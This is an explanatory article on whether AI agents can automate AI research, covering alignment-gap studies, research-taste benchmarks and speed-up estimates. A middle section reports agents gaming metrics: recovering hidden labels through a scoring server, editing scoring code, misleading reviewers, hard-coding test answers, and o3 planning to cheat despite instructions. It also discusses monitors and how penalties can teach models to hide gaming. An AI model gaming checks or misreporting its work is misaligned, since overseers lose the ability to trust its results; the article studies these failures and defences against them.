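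The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. It usually also did better in Petri, a tool in which one language model plays a difficult user over several turns and a judge scores the worst behaviour it draws out. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their gains did not carry over.

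*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's longer account of the study, shows that the check for damage was weaker than it sounds. The best methods lowered the model's score for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. All passed because the test had only 200 prompts and the rule rejected a method only if the drop exceeded the noise, about 11 to 13 points. A rule that rejects only statistically significant damage becomes more lenient as the test gets smaller.

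For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%. But the human figure is an average of six people's ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and only 20% better than the best human idea. The agents could also revise their methods after seeing scores, which the people could not. Agents that started from a human's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own, which fits the earlier finding that specific ideas do not help.

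In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. Unlike the weak-to-strong team, the researchers ran the search on the large model itself, so the result did not have to hold at a different scale. But the agent had used the same kind of Petri audit to guide its search as the one that produced the 65% figure, and the comparison covers only these ten failures.

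### How agents have compared with people

METR built RE-Bench to compare agents with human experts on machine learning research engineering. In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast about the early results, the host says that people needed time to understand a task and achieved little in the first two hours, but then kept making progress. Agents made progress almost at once but later tended to get stuck in loops, and overall they still lagged behind the experts.

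In both Anthropic studies, agents did better than people on tasks that a program can score, but the people had far less time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

Tasks that require a new method have been harder. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave an agent the data, baselines and scoring script from each of five award-level papers from 2025, but not the paper's new method. An agent running GPT-5 beat the baselines in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also outperformed the published method. The failures included impatience, poor use of time and too much confidence in weak hypotheses, and progress levelled off after about nine hours. Claude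 Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so the results are best read as a measure of agents in late 2025.

### How agents game a metric

Metric gaming means raising the score by a route that does not achieve the purpose of the task. A search program can stumble on such a route, as Sakana's did with its GPU kernels. An agent can also look for one, because it can read the code and work out how the score depends on it. The recent studies describe five main kinds:

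- Exploiting quirks of the data. In the weak-to-strong study, some agents found patterns in the mathematics and coding sets that predicted the right label without any help from the teacher.
- Relying on luck. Agents tried many seeds, or submitted the same model again, until noise produced a better score.
- Obtaining the answers. Some weak-to-strong agents recovered hidden labels through the scoring server, and others found the labels for the coding task by a route that bypassed both the teacher and the student.
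- Memorising the test. An agent wrote the expected answers to particular test items into its program.
- Interfering with the checks. Agents changed the scoring code or described a forbidden method in a misleading way to get it past a reviewer.

How often agents game their scores depends heavily on the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%, and on one task o3 did it in every run. RE-Bench let the model read the whole scoring function and its tasks were harder, which may explain the difference.

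Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference in METR's test of one task. The model planned to game the score in 16 of 20 runs with the original instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results for the other versions of the prompt. The rate was still 80% when o3 was told not to cheat, 70% when it was told not to "reward hack", and 95% when it was asked to use methods the designer had intended. With 20 runs each, the standard error is about nine points, so these figures are not evidence that any instruction helped. When METR asked o3 whether one such plan followed the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times, so it was not simply misunderstanding the task.

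METR found the cases in two ways. On RE-Bench, its staff examined unusually high scores and then read every run on the tasks where they had found gaming. On tasks scored only as pass or fail, a second language model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. METR compared the two methods on runs by an older Claude model. Both methods found two of the cases, the second model alone found two more, and the check of high scores alone found one more.

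A standard way to estimate the total number of cases, including any that both methods missed, is to multiply the two methods' counts and divide by the overlap. Here this gives 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6, one more than the five they found. The estimate assumes that the two methods miss cases independently. Blatant cases are easier for both to catch, so the true number is probably higher, and with so few cases the estimate is very rough.

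Chen and colleagues had one model scan every transcript, including the agents' written reasoning, and another review those it flagged. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten copied the format of a benchmark in the training data, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer, with some doing both. Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three of its leaderboard. The researchers caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

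### Two agents with the same instructions

The rate also depends on the agent. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran an autoresearch loop on a problem from their app, which checks recitations of the Quran. The program had to identify the verses in a noisy transcript and split the text between them. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 had three runs each, limited to 30 experiments or one hour. The score was the sum of the errors, and an empty program scored 2.0.

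| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, first study | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Hard-coded verse numbers per solution, first study | 0 | 19 to 41 |
| Average error on new recordings, second study, finding and splitting verses only | 0.121 | 0.085 |

In the first study, Codex appeared to be about ten times as good as Claude Code. Both agents had invented much the same algorithm, and Codex was only modestly ahead after 13 experiments, when Claude Code stopped. Codex gained most of its lead afterwards by writing answers for particular recordings into the program. The instructions did not forbid this. The set-up also made it easy, because the agents worked on the same recordings that determined the score and a report on each failure showed the correct answer.

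For the second study, the researchers held back a test set, told both agents about it, removed the answers from the failure reports and isolated each run from the others. Codex then hard-coded no answers. Its algorithm was slightly better than Claude Code's on new recordings, so its earlier gaming had hidden a good solution. Codex lost overall only because one of its programs failed to reject a recording that contained no recitation. The test set had just two such recordings, so one mistake added 0.5 to the error.

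The researchers changed four things at once, so they cannot tell which change stopped the hard-coding. Three runs of each agent on one task also provide little evidence of how either would behave on other tasks. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models game metrics more often, though they do it in more sophisticated ways.

Both agents in the loop flagged the same training example as wrongly labelled and declined to fit it, and a human check confirmed the mistake.

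### What the defences can catch

The first defence is a scorer the agent cannot edit. Ning and colleagues had an outside script time the image classifier, so the agents could not report a false speed. This prevents tampering, but all the gaming in the weak-to-strong study happened with a scoring server the agents could not touch. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, about ten across hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and gamed the score in the same ways.

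An approval step before training can stop some of the rest. In the August study, the scorer rejected any model whose code the monitor had not approved, and changing the code cancelled the approval. Monitors also need testing, and Garikaparthi and colleagues planted known examples of gaming in their own runs to improve the agent that audits ResearchGym.

Testing on fresh data exposes memorised answers and most lucky scores, but it can miss tricks that exploit patterns created by how a dataset was built. The weak-to-strong researchers had included test problems that were harder than the training problems, but such tricks still worked on the mathematics and coding data because the harder problems had been built in the same way and had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing ideas on entirely new datasets. A sound method can also fail there, as the second method did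 on code, so a low score alone does not show whether a method is a trick or just works on a narrow range of data.

Someone therefore has to read the winning idea. This is practical because a search may try 1,600 methods but produces only a few winners. The weak-to-strong researchers spent far less time understanding the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. In the August study, short papers made the reading easier, and a second monitor rejected any paper that did not match its code.

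Reading an agent's output works best when the agent openly describes what it is doing. METR easily recognised some gaming because the model explained its strategy, but other cases took careful reading by someone who knew the task. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it gaming its score can teach it to hide the gaming, and recommends fixing the flaw in the scoring instead. Wen and colleagues expect that agents trained only on outcomes will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify. They suggest also training agents to make their ideas legible, though agents could learn to game a reward for legibility too.

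## Research work that no single number settles

Before the agents in Anthropic's alignment study began, people had decided that deception was worth reducing, which benchmarks would measure it and how to combine the scores. No program could have scored those decisions. At least six of a researcher's activities have the same problem:

| Activity | What would settle it | Why there is no score |
|---|---|---|
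| Choosing the question | How much later work builds on the answer | The evidence takes years to appear, and only for questions that someone pursued |
| Designing the evaluation | Whether the metric predicts what people want in practice | Checking a metric takes another measure that people trust more |
| Interpreting an ambiguous result | Experiments that separate the possible causes | They cost compute, and someone has to think of the causes first |
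| Deciding when to abandon a direction | Carrying on to see what happens | A team that stops never learns what another month would have brought |
| Forming concepts | Whether a concept helps people explain and predict | The aim is understanding, and people with different purposes need different concepts |
| Judging whether an explanation is true | Predictions that it gets right and its rivals get wrong | Several explanations can fit the same data, and experts disagree about how much evidence is enough |

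### Expensive checks and missing criteria

A laboratory with unlimited computers and time could resolve most ambiguous results by running every experiment that might separate the causes, and it could pursue every direction it was tempted to drop. Interpreting results and choosing directions lack a score mainly because checking takes so much computation and time, and cheaper computation will help. But the laboratory's staff could still look at the same results and disagree about whether a concept is useful or which of two safety benchmarks matters more, because they have no agreed criterion.

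A team can score its past choices of research questions, because after five years it may be fairly clear which ones were worth asking. But it cannot use that score to make this year's choice.

Some tasks have a criterion for success that nobody can safely apply. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". For example, a model either would or would not seize control of a company's computers if it could, but nobody should test this by giving it the chance.

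People can also share a mistaken criterion. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) discusses tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Soundly estimating the probability that the next generation of AI agents is not scheming (secretly working against its developers) involves several such tasks. Suppose 101 judges are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right about 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but adding judges does not help if they all make the same mistake.

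### Choosing the question

Research taste is the ability to tell in advance which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six language models for it in *IdeaTaste*. They gave the models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that people published in 2026.

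A program reduced every paper and proposal to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A part of a human paper counted as covered if one of the most similar proposals agreed on it. Agreement on common features counted for less, using this formula:

weight = −log₂ p

Here p is the share of human papers that have a match for that part among similar human papers. If 80% have a match for their type of contribution, the weight is 0.32. If 5% have a match for their research plan, the weight is 4.32, more than 13 times as much.

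By this measure, human papers covered only 11% to 14% of one another's ideas, and the models' proposals averaged 18% of that level. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the human papers, for similar reasons, but seldom had the same approaches and plans.

A proposal that matches no human paper might still be good, so experts reviewed a sample without knowing who had written what. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. The AI proposals that matched no human paper did worst.

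The matching score is a doubtful measure of taste. In machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, covered up to 6.0% of the human ideas, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released 15 months later, covered at most 2.3%. Either taste has not improved along with other abilities, or the score is biased toward models that write conventional proposals.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar gap in political science between choosing a question and working out how to answer it. The study had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist James Snyder, judging which design would answer its question more convincingly and which question would be more informative to answer.

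GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's 9% of the time, while almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have won more than half the time. Most models still lost on the choice of question, but the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that, at least in their field, the quality of a question may not be a stable property that a model could aim for.

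### Designing the evaluation

Any single score depends on someone's view of what matters. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, had agents develop programs that steer a simulated four-legged robot around obstacles. They tested each program at six densities of obstacles and gave the crowded rooms more weight. Two invented programs show how much this choice can matter:

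| Obstacles per 100 m² | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | Plain average | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | | |
| Program A, success rate | 98% | 97% | 95% | 80% | 60% | 45% | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| Program B, success rate | 90% | 89% | 88% | 80% | 68% | 56% | 78.5% | 73.7% |

Program A has the better plain average, but program B has the better weighted score. The researchers chose the weights because they cared about how well the robot coped with rooms more crowded than those it trained in. Someone whose robot will work in nearly empty warehouses should choose different weights. An agent that optimises the weighted score cannot discover from the score that the weights should depend on where the robot will work.

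### Interpreting a result and deciding when to stop

Suppose a new optimizer lowers the loss slightly with two seeds and diverges with a third. It may be a good method that needs a lower learning rate, or a useless one whose two good results were luck, or the code may have a bug. Each possibility needs a different experiment. Even an agent that reads the logs has to decide how many more runs to spend on the idea.

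Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of judgement directly. They gave each of two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS but was not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar inputs. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a GPU budget. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

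The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions much like those the authors had taken, but the authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

One reason was that the agents dismissed promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets. If a method truly raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, an unpaired comparison on 100 examples has only about a 12% chance of finding a significant difference. An agent that stops after one such test will usually abandon a method that works. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

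The agents got feedback on their drafts from AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. No automated review recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They could learn from the reviews that the paper was not good enough, but they needed judgement to see that they should start again.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software produced nearly all the same failures. Two projects are still a small sample, and stronger models have come out since.

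### Sparse autoencoders and the aim of understanding

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, so it depends heavily on concepts and explanations. Work on sparse autoencoders, one of its most popular tools, shows what can happen when researchers rank methods by a convenient number.

A language model represents each token internally as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the list by adding together a few patterns from a large dictionary, which may hold tens of thousands. Researchers hoped that each pattern, called a latent, would stand for one concept, such as "legal language" or "a request for something dangerous". A common training loss is:

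loss = reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active latents

The first term rewards the autoencoder for preserving the information in the activations, and the second for using few latents. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then compared autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against the average number of active latents. They considered a new design better if it had a lower error with the same average number of active latents.

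Both measures take little compute, are continuous and have low noise, so they meet most of Wei's checklist. However, neither measures whether a latent stands for a concept. Suppose one latent is active for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active for "snake", but the autoencoder can build "starts with S" into the "snake" latent and switch the other one off for that word. The reconstruction is just as good and the description is sparser, so the score improves. This is called feature absorption, and it means that someone who relies on the "starts with S" latent will miss "snake".

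In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported comparing sparse autoencoders with linear probes on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes are an older and much simpler method that trains a weighted sum of a model's activations on labelled examples. The probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts that differed from the training examples. A detector built from a single autoencoder latent could not fit the training examples. One with about 20 latents did fit them, but did clearly worse than the probes on the unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

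The team also trained probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. These did worse too, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information useful for the task. This can happen even when the reconstruction error is low. If the signal for harmful intent makes up 0.5% of the variation in the activations, losing all of it barely changes the error. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap, and the team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

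The test on detecting harmful prompts did not settle how useful autoencoders are either. A probe finds only concepts for which someone already has labelled examples, while an autoencoder might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. The team itself found autoencoders fairly useful for spotting flaws in datasets. An autoencoder can therefore be a poor detector but a good source of hypotheses, and researchers have no common scale for comparing the two.

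Other practical tasks have a similar limit. Suppose a team uses an interpretability tool to build a monitor that flags misbehaviour. The team can plant known cases and count how many the monitor catches, which is much easier than scoring an explanation. But the monitor could catch every planted case by detecting a feature that real cases lack, and the count would not show whether the tool explains the model's reasoning correctly.

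### How well experts agree

When no program can compute a verdict, the obvious substitute is the judgement of experienced researchers. The two NeurIPS experiments, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers, indicate how reliable this judgement is. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the variation in review scores was subjective.

If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would disagree on 37.5% of them. The real committees disagreed on about 25%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.75 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625), or 0.33. In the *MKA* study of professional work, where experts marked answers against pass-or-fail criteria, the judge agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.91.

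Weak agreement between committees also makes acceptance by a conference poor evidence that an AI system does good research. On the same round figures, each committee accepts about 17% of the papers that the other rejects (12.5 of every 75). A developer who submitted ten papers of that quality would have an 84% chance of at least one acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the developer would not have to mention the rejected papers.

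In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to obtain better labels and then tested models against them. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

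Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, the figure was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only for the 65 of 353 preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often each proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. Both figures describe clear cases, and researchers in this study agreed far less on typical pairs.

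The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The others scored as low as about 41%, and all were within two standard errors of chance. The standard error for a guesser on 92 pairs is about 5 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would be expected to score about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it saw one proposal at a time.

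The models also made errors that people could avoid. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 such pairs by 17 points. Models that saw examples of researchers' preferences often learned crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

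A model's general ability poorly predicted its score. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents, but both performed near chance. The benchmark has too few pairs to show reliably which models judge proposals better.

The researchers may also have had too little time. Working alone, they had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark may therefore measure first impressions, which a model could be right to disagree with.

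### Making the work measurable

One reply to these problems is that much of this work lacks a score only because nobody has built one. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* takes this approach in a research agenda for turning conceptual problems in AI alignment into concrete, measurable tasks. The best evidence for this reply comes from *TasteVal*, which measures one part of research taste using results rather than expert opinion.

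The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second, fixed model writes and runs all the code. Each of the eight machine learning tasks has a score that can rise well beyond what experts achieve. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computation on one H100 GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two per task, and their best attempt on each task became the baseline.

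Taste then becomes a ratio:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ GPU hours the model needs to reach it

If an expert uses all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The leading models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. Models are quickly getting better at matching an expert's result with few experiments, but they are improving more slowly at surpassing it.

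*TasteVal* therefore lets a program score two of the six activities, interpreting results and deciding when to abandon an approach, by holding the other four fixed. People chose the problem, wrote the scoring program and made sure that feedback was quick, and *TasteVal* warns that this setup may overstate progress in automating research taste. The setup probably also explains much of the contrast with *TASTE*, because a model in *TasteVal* learns after every experiment whether its guess was right, while a model in *TASTE* has to judge a plan without any results.

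How well researchers choose questions has been harder to measure. *TastyBench* used citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, as a proxy for the quality of a project. Leading models were bad at predicting from summaries which of two papers would gather citations faster, but the developers suspected that the proxy was flawed. A paper can gather citations quickly because its topic is fashionable or its authors are famous, so a model trained to predict citations could learn to favor fashionable topics.

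Whether a task can be made measurable depends on why it lacked a score. If checking results took too many resources, a good benchmark can reduce the amount needed, as *TasteVal* does with small tasks and a fixed budget. If people had no agreed criterion, the benchmark's designers have to choose one, and people then disagree about whether they chose well. For example, researchers had two precise measures for sparse autoencoders for years, but the important argument was about whether those were the right measures.

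### Trial and error instead of taste

The other reply is that agents may not need taste if they can try enough ideas. An agent that doesn't know which of 100 changes will work can test them all. Some evidence supports this, since specific starting ideas did not help the agents in the weak-to-strong study or in the later one by Chen and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues tested the value of taste more directly. An earlier version of their loop, modelled on autoresearch, had drifted into small refinements of its best result. They added a fixed record for every experiment, where agents had to write a prediction and what would count against it before training began. They also built a queryable record of one researcher's preferences and habits of reasoning, which agents could consult about what to read, what to try next and how to analyse results. They ran the whole system across 11 lines of research,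 once with this record of preferences and once without it.

Both versions refuted about three quarters of their own hypotheses, and neither drifted. The version without the record of the researcher's taste produced the best trained program. The version with the record explored different ideas, and only it looked for ways for the robot to adapt while running. It also carried lessons from one line of research to another, while the other version had to keep rediscovering them. The experiment covered one researcher's taste and one pair of runs, so chance could account for much of the difference. Still, the results suggest that writing down predictions in advance did more to prevent drift than the record did.

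How far trial and error can go depends on how much time and money each trial takes. Suppose one idea in 100 works. Finding it takes about 100 trials, which cost $25 in autoresearch and $4,300 with full nanochat runs. If each trial is a research programme that takes a year, a laboratory will never get through 100. Someone whose ideas work one time in 20 needs a fifth as many trials. That difference hardly matters when a trial costs 25 cents, but it may decide whether a year-long programme is worth starting.

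More trials also help only if they differ from one another. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong and colleagues increased the number of proposals by up to 17 times, but coverage of human ideas levelled off far below the human level. Giving the models a map of the field, or letting them read one another's proposals, changed how widely the proposals spread but brought them little closer to what people went on to do. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the result does not show how well the models would do if they could learn from failures.

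Trial and error also needs a score to identify which trials succeeded, so it can replace the choice of an idea only once someone has fixed the question and the metric. As Kirgis and colleagues put it, "Agents can't hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses". Any test of whether taste is worth adding has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues compared their two versions by a score that could not measure the value of a new direction. A fairer comparison would also have robotics experts read both sets of findings, without knowing which was which, and say which they would rather build on. Those experts could disagree as much as the NeurIPS committees did.

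## How much of AI research the argument covers

AI can speed up AI research even if programs can score only part of the work. If that part takes up most of a researcher's week, automating it would help while people continue to choose the questions. How much it would help depends on the size of that part.

### From a share of the work to an overall speed-up

Suppose a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before:

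overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If 60% of the work becomes ten times as fast, a project that took 100 days takes 40 + 6 = 46 days, a speed-up of 2.2 times. If the 60% took no time, the other 40 days would remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2.5 times. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can run only partly in parallel.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast | Limit |
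|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |

Once the checkable work is ten times as fast, a team gains more by making another activity checkable than by speeding up the same work further.

To estimate p, a team needs a breakdown of its hours. Epoch AI's interviews with researchers in 2024 gave an early list of activities, from before agents did much of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use agents, sorts their work by a newer Epoch AI list of six phases. The percentages below are invented to show the calculation:

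| Phase | Share of working hours | Part a program could judge | Checkable share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what to work on | 5% | None | 0% |
| Design ideas and specifications | 15% | A fifth | 3% |
| Build code and datasets | 40% | Nine tenths | 36% |
| Run training and evaluations | 20% | Four fifths | 16% |
| Analyse results | 15% | A third | 5% |
| Communicate | 5% | None | 0% |

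The last column adds up to 60%. A team can fill in its own table by logging its hours for a few weeks and noting, for each piece of work, whether a program could have accepted or rejected the result without anyone reading it. Time spent building and auditing the scoring programs counts as work that a program can't check.

OpenAI's report breaks down the output of the company's agents by category, measured in tokens. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August, technical help and run monitoring had grown notably, while high-level planning was still a very small share. Token counts are a poor substitute for hours, however, because a decision that takes a month of thought may fit in one sentence.

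The formula assumes that the slow work stays the same size and that fast work cannot replace it. It underestimates the speed-up if a team can run a hundred quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, and overestimates it if experiments have to wait for GPUs. OpenAI reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but its computing capacity had also grown, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

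The unscored work also takes up a larger share of a project's time as the rest gets faster. In the 60% example, its share grows from 40% to 87% (40 of 46 days). OpenAI similarly predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will become the important bottlenecks.

### Time horizons and the tasks without a score

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task a model completes in half its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of them software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

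The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. METR sets a task's length to the average time of the people who completed it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, allowed for failed attempts and for the small number of people who tried each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks attracted stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

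METR's update also included tasks that people had to judge. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results are hard to reconcile, but both can be true if an evaluation can meet METR's minimum standard without being one its staff would want to run. Either way, the models have improved but are still well short of what they can do on coding tasks. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

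These results fit the checkable-work argument, but they are weak evidence for it. Designing an evaluation differs from fixing a program in many ways besides how easily someone can check the result. Evaluation design also has no doubling time to compare with the 3.6 months. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Such tasks lack a score that is easy to compute, which makes them hard to train on and also makes progress hard to measure, so even rapid improvement might go unnoticed for a while.

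Sayash Kapoor, who worked with Kirgis to test agents on open-ended research, welcomed METR's new tasks. He was not surprised that models fell short on them, and he thinks a fuller understanding will need much more work.

METR's tests of individual models show a similar split. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. An agent that is good at optimising a given measure may therefore still choose the wrong one to optimise.

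METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its results on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its findings before METR signed off on it.

Even the checkable tasks leave out much of a long project. METR (2026) notes that the tasks in its suite are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. A time horizon of several months on these tasks would not show that an agent could replace someone on a project that long.

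### What agents finish inside OpenAI

Data from inside a laboratory avoid some of these problems, because the tasks are ones that researchers needed done. In November, OpenAI followed its September report with a sequel of the same name, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), about where its agents speed up research and where their performance is still uneven. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these rates of success without human intervention:

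| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. If a team stops giving its agents tasks they can't do, its success rate will rise even if the agents haven't changed.

The rates may also leave out the work that is hardest to check. For its September report, OpenAI had an agent classify each session as a success or a failure and excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures follow the same method, they cover only the delegated tasks whose outcome a language model could classify. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they have reason not to delegate those whose results they could not check.

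A success rate becomes a speed-up only after someone has paid for the checking. Suppose a task would take a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability q, and checking the agent's result takes c hours. If the agent fails, the person does the task from scratch:

speed-up = T ÷ (c + (1 − q) × T)

For a three-hour task:

| Agent's success rate | 15 minutes to check | 90 minutes to check |
|---|---|---|
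| 25% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 46% | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| 79% | 3.4 | 1.4 |

If an agent succeeds 46% of the time on a task that would take a person three hours, delegating the task saves time only if checking the result takes less than 83 minutes (46% of that time). A test suite can check code in seconds, but a person may need more than 83 minutes to check an unfamiliar analysis closely, so delegating to the same agent can save time on code and lose time on analysis. This calculation leaves out any useful work from a failed attempt, such as a half-finished program that a person can complete.

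Checking still takes a researcher's time when several agents run at once. In October, OpenAI's agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher's day, but a researcher who has to read everything they produce still has only one day to do it.

### A checkable task that agents still fail

Agents' success rates differ greatly between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Inference code is the software that runs a finished model for its users.

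If only checkability mattered, writing inference code should be among the tasks agents do best, because a program can compare the new code's output with the old code's and time both. AlphaEvolve used this kind of signal to improve a kernel used in Gemini's training. Success is less clearly defined when checking a training run, since an agent may have to judge whether a rise in the loss is temporary or the start of a failure.

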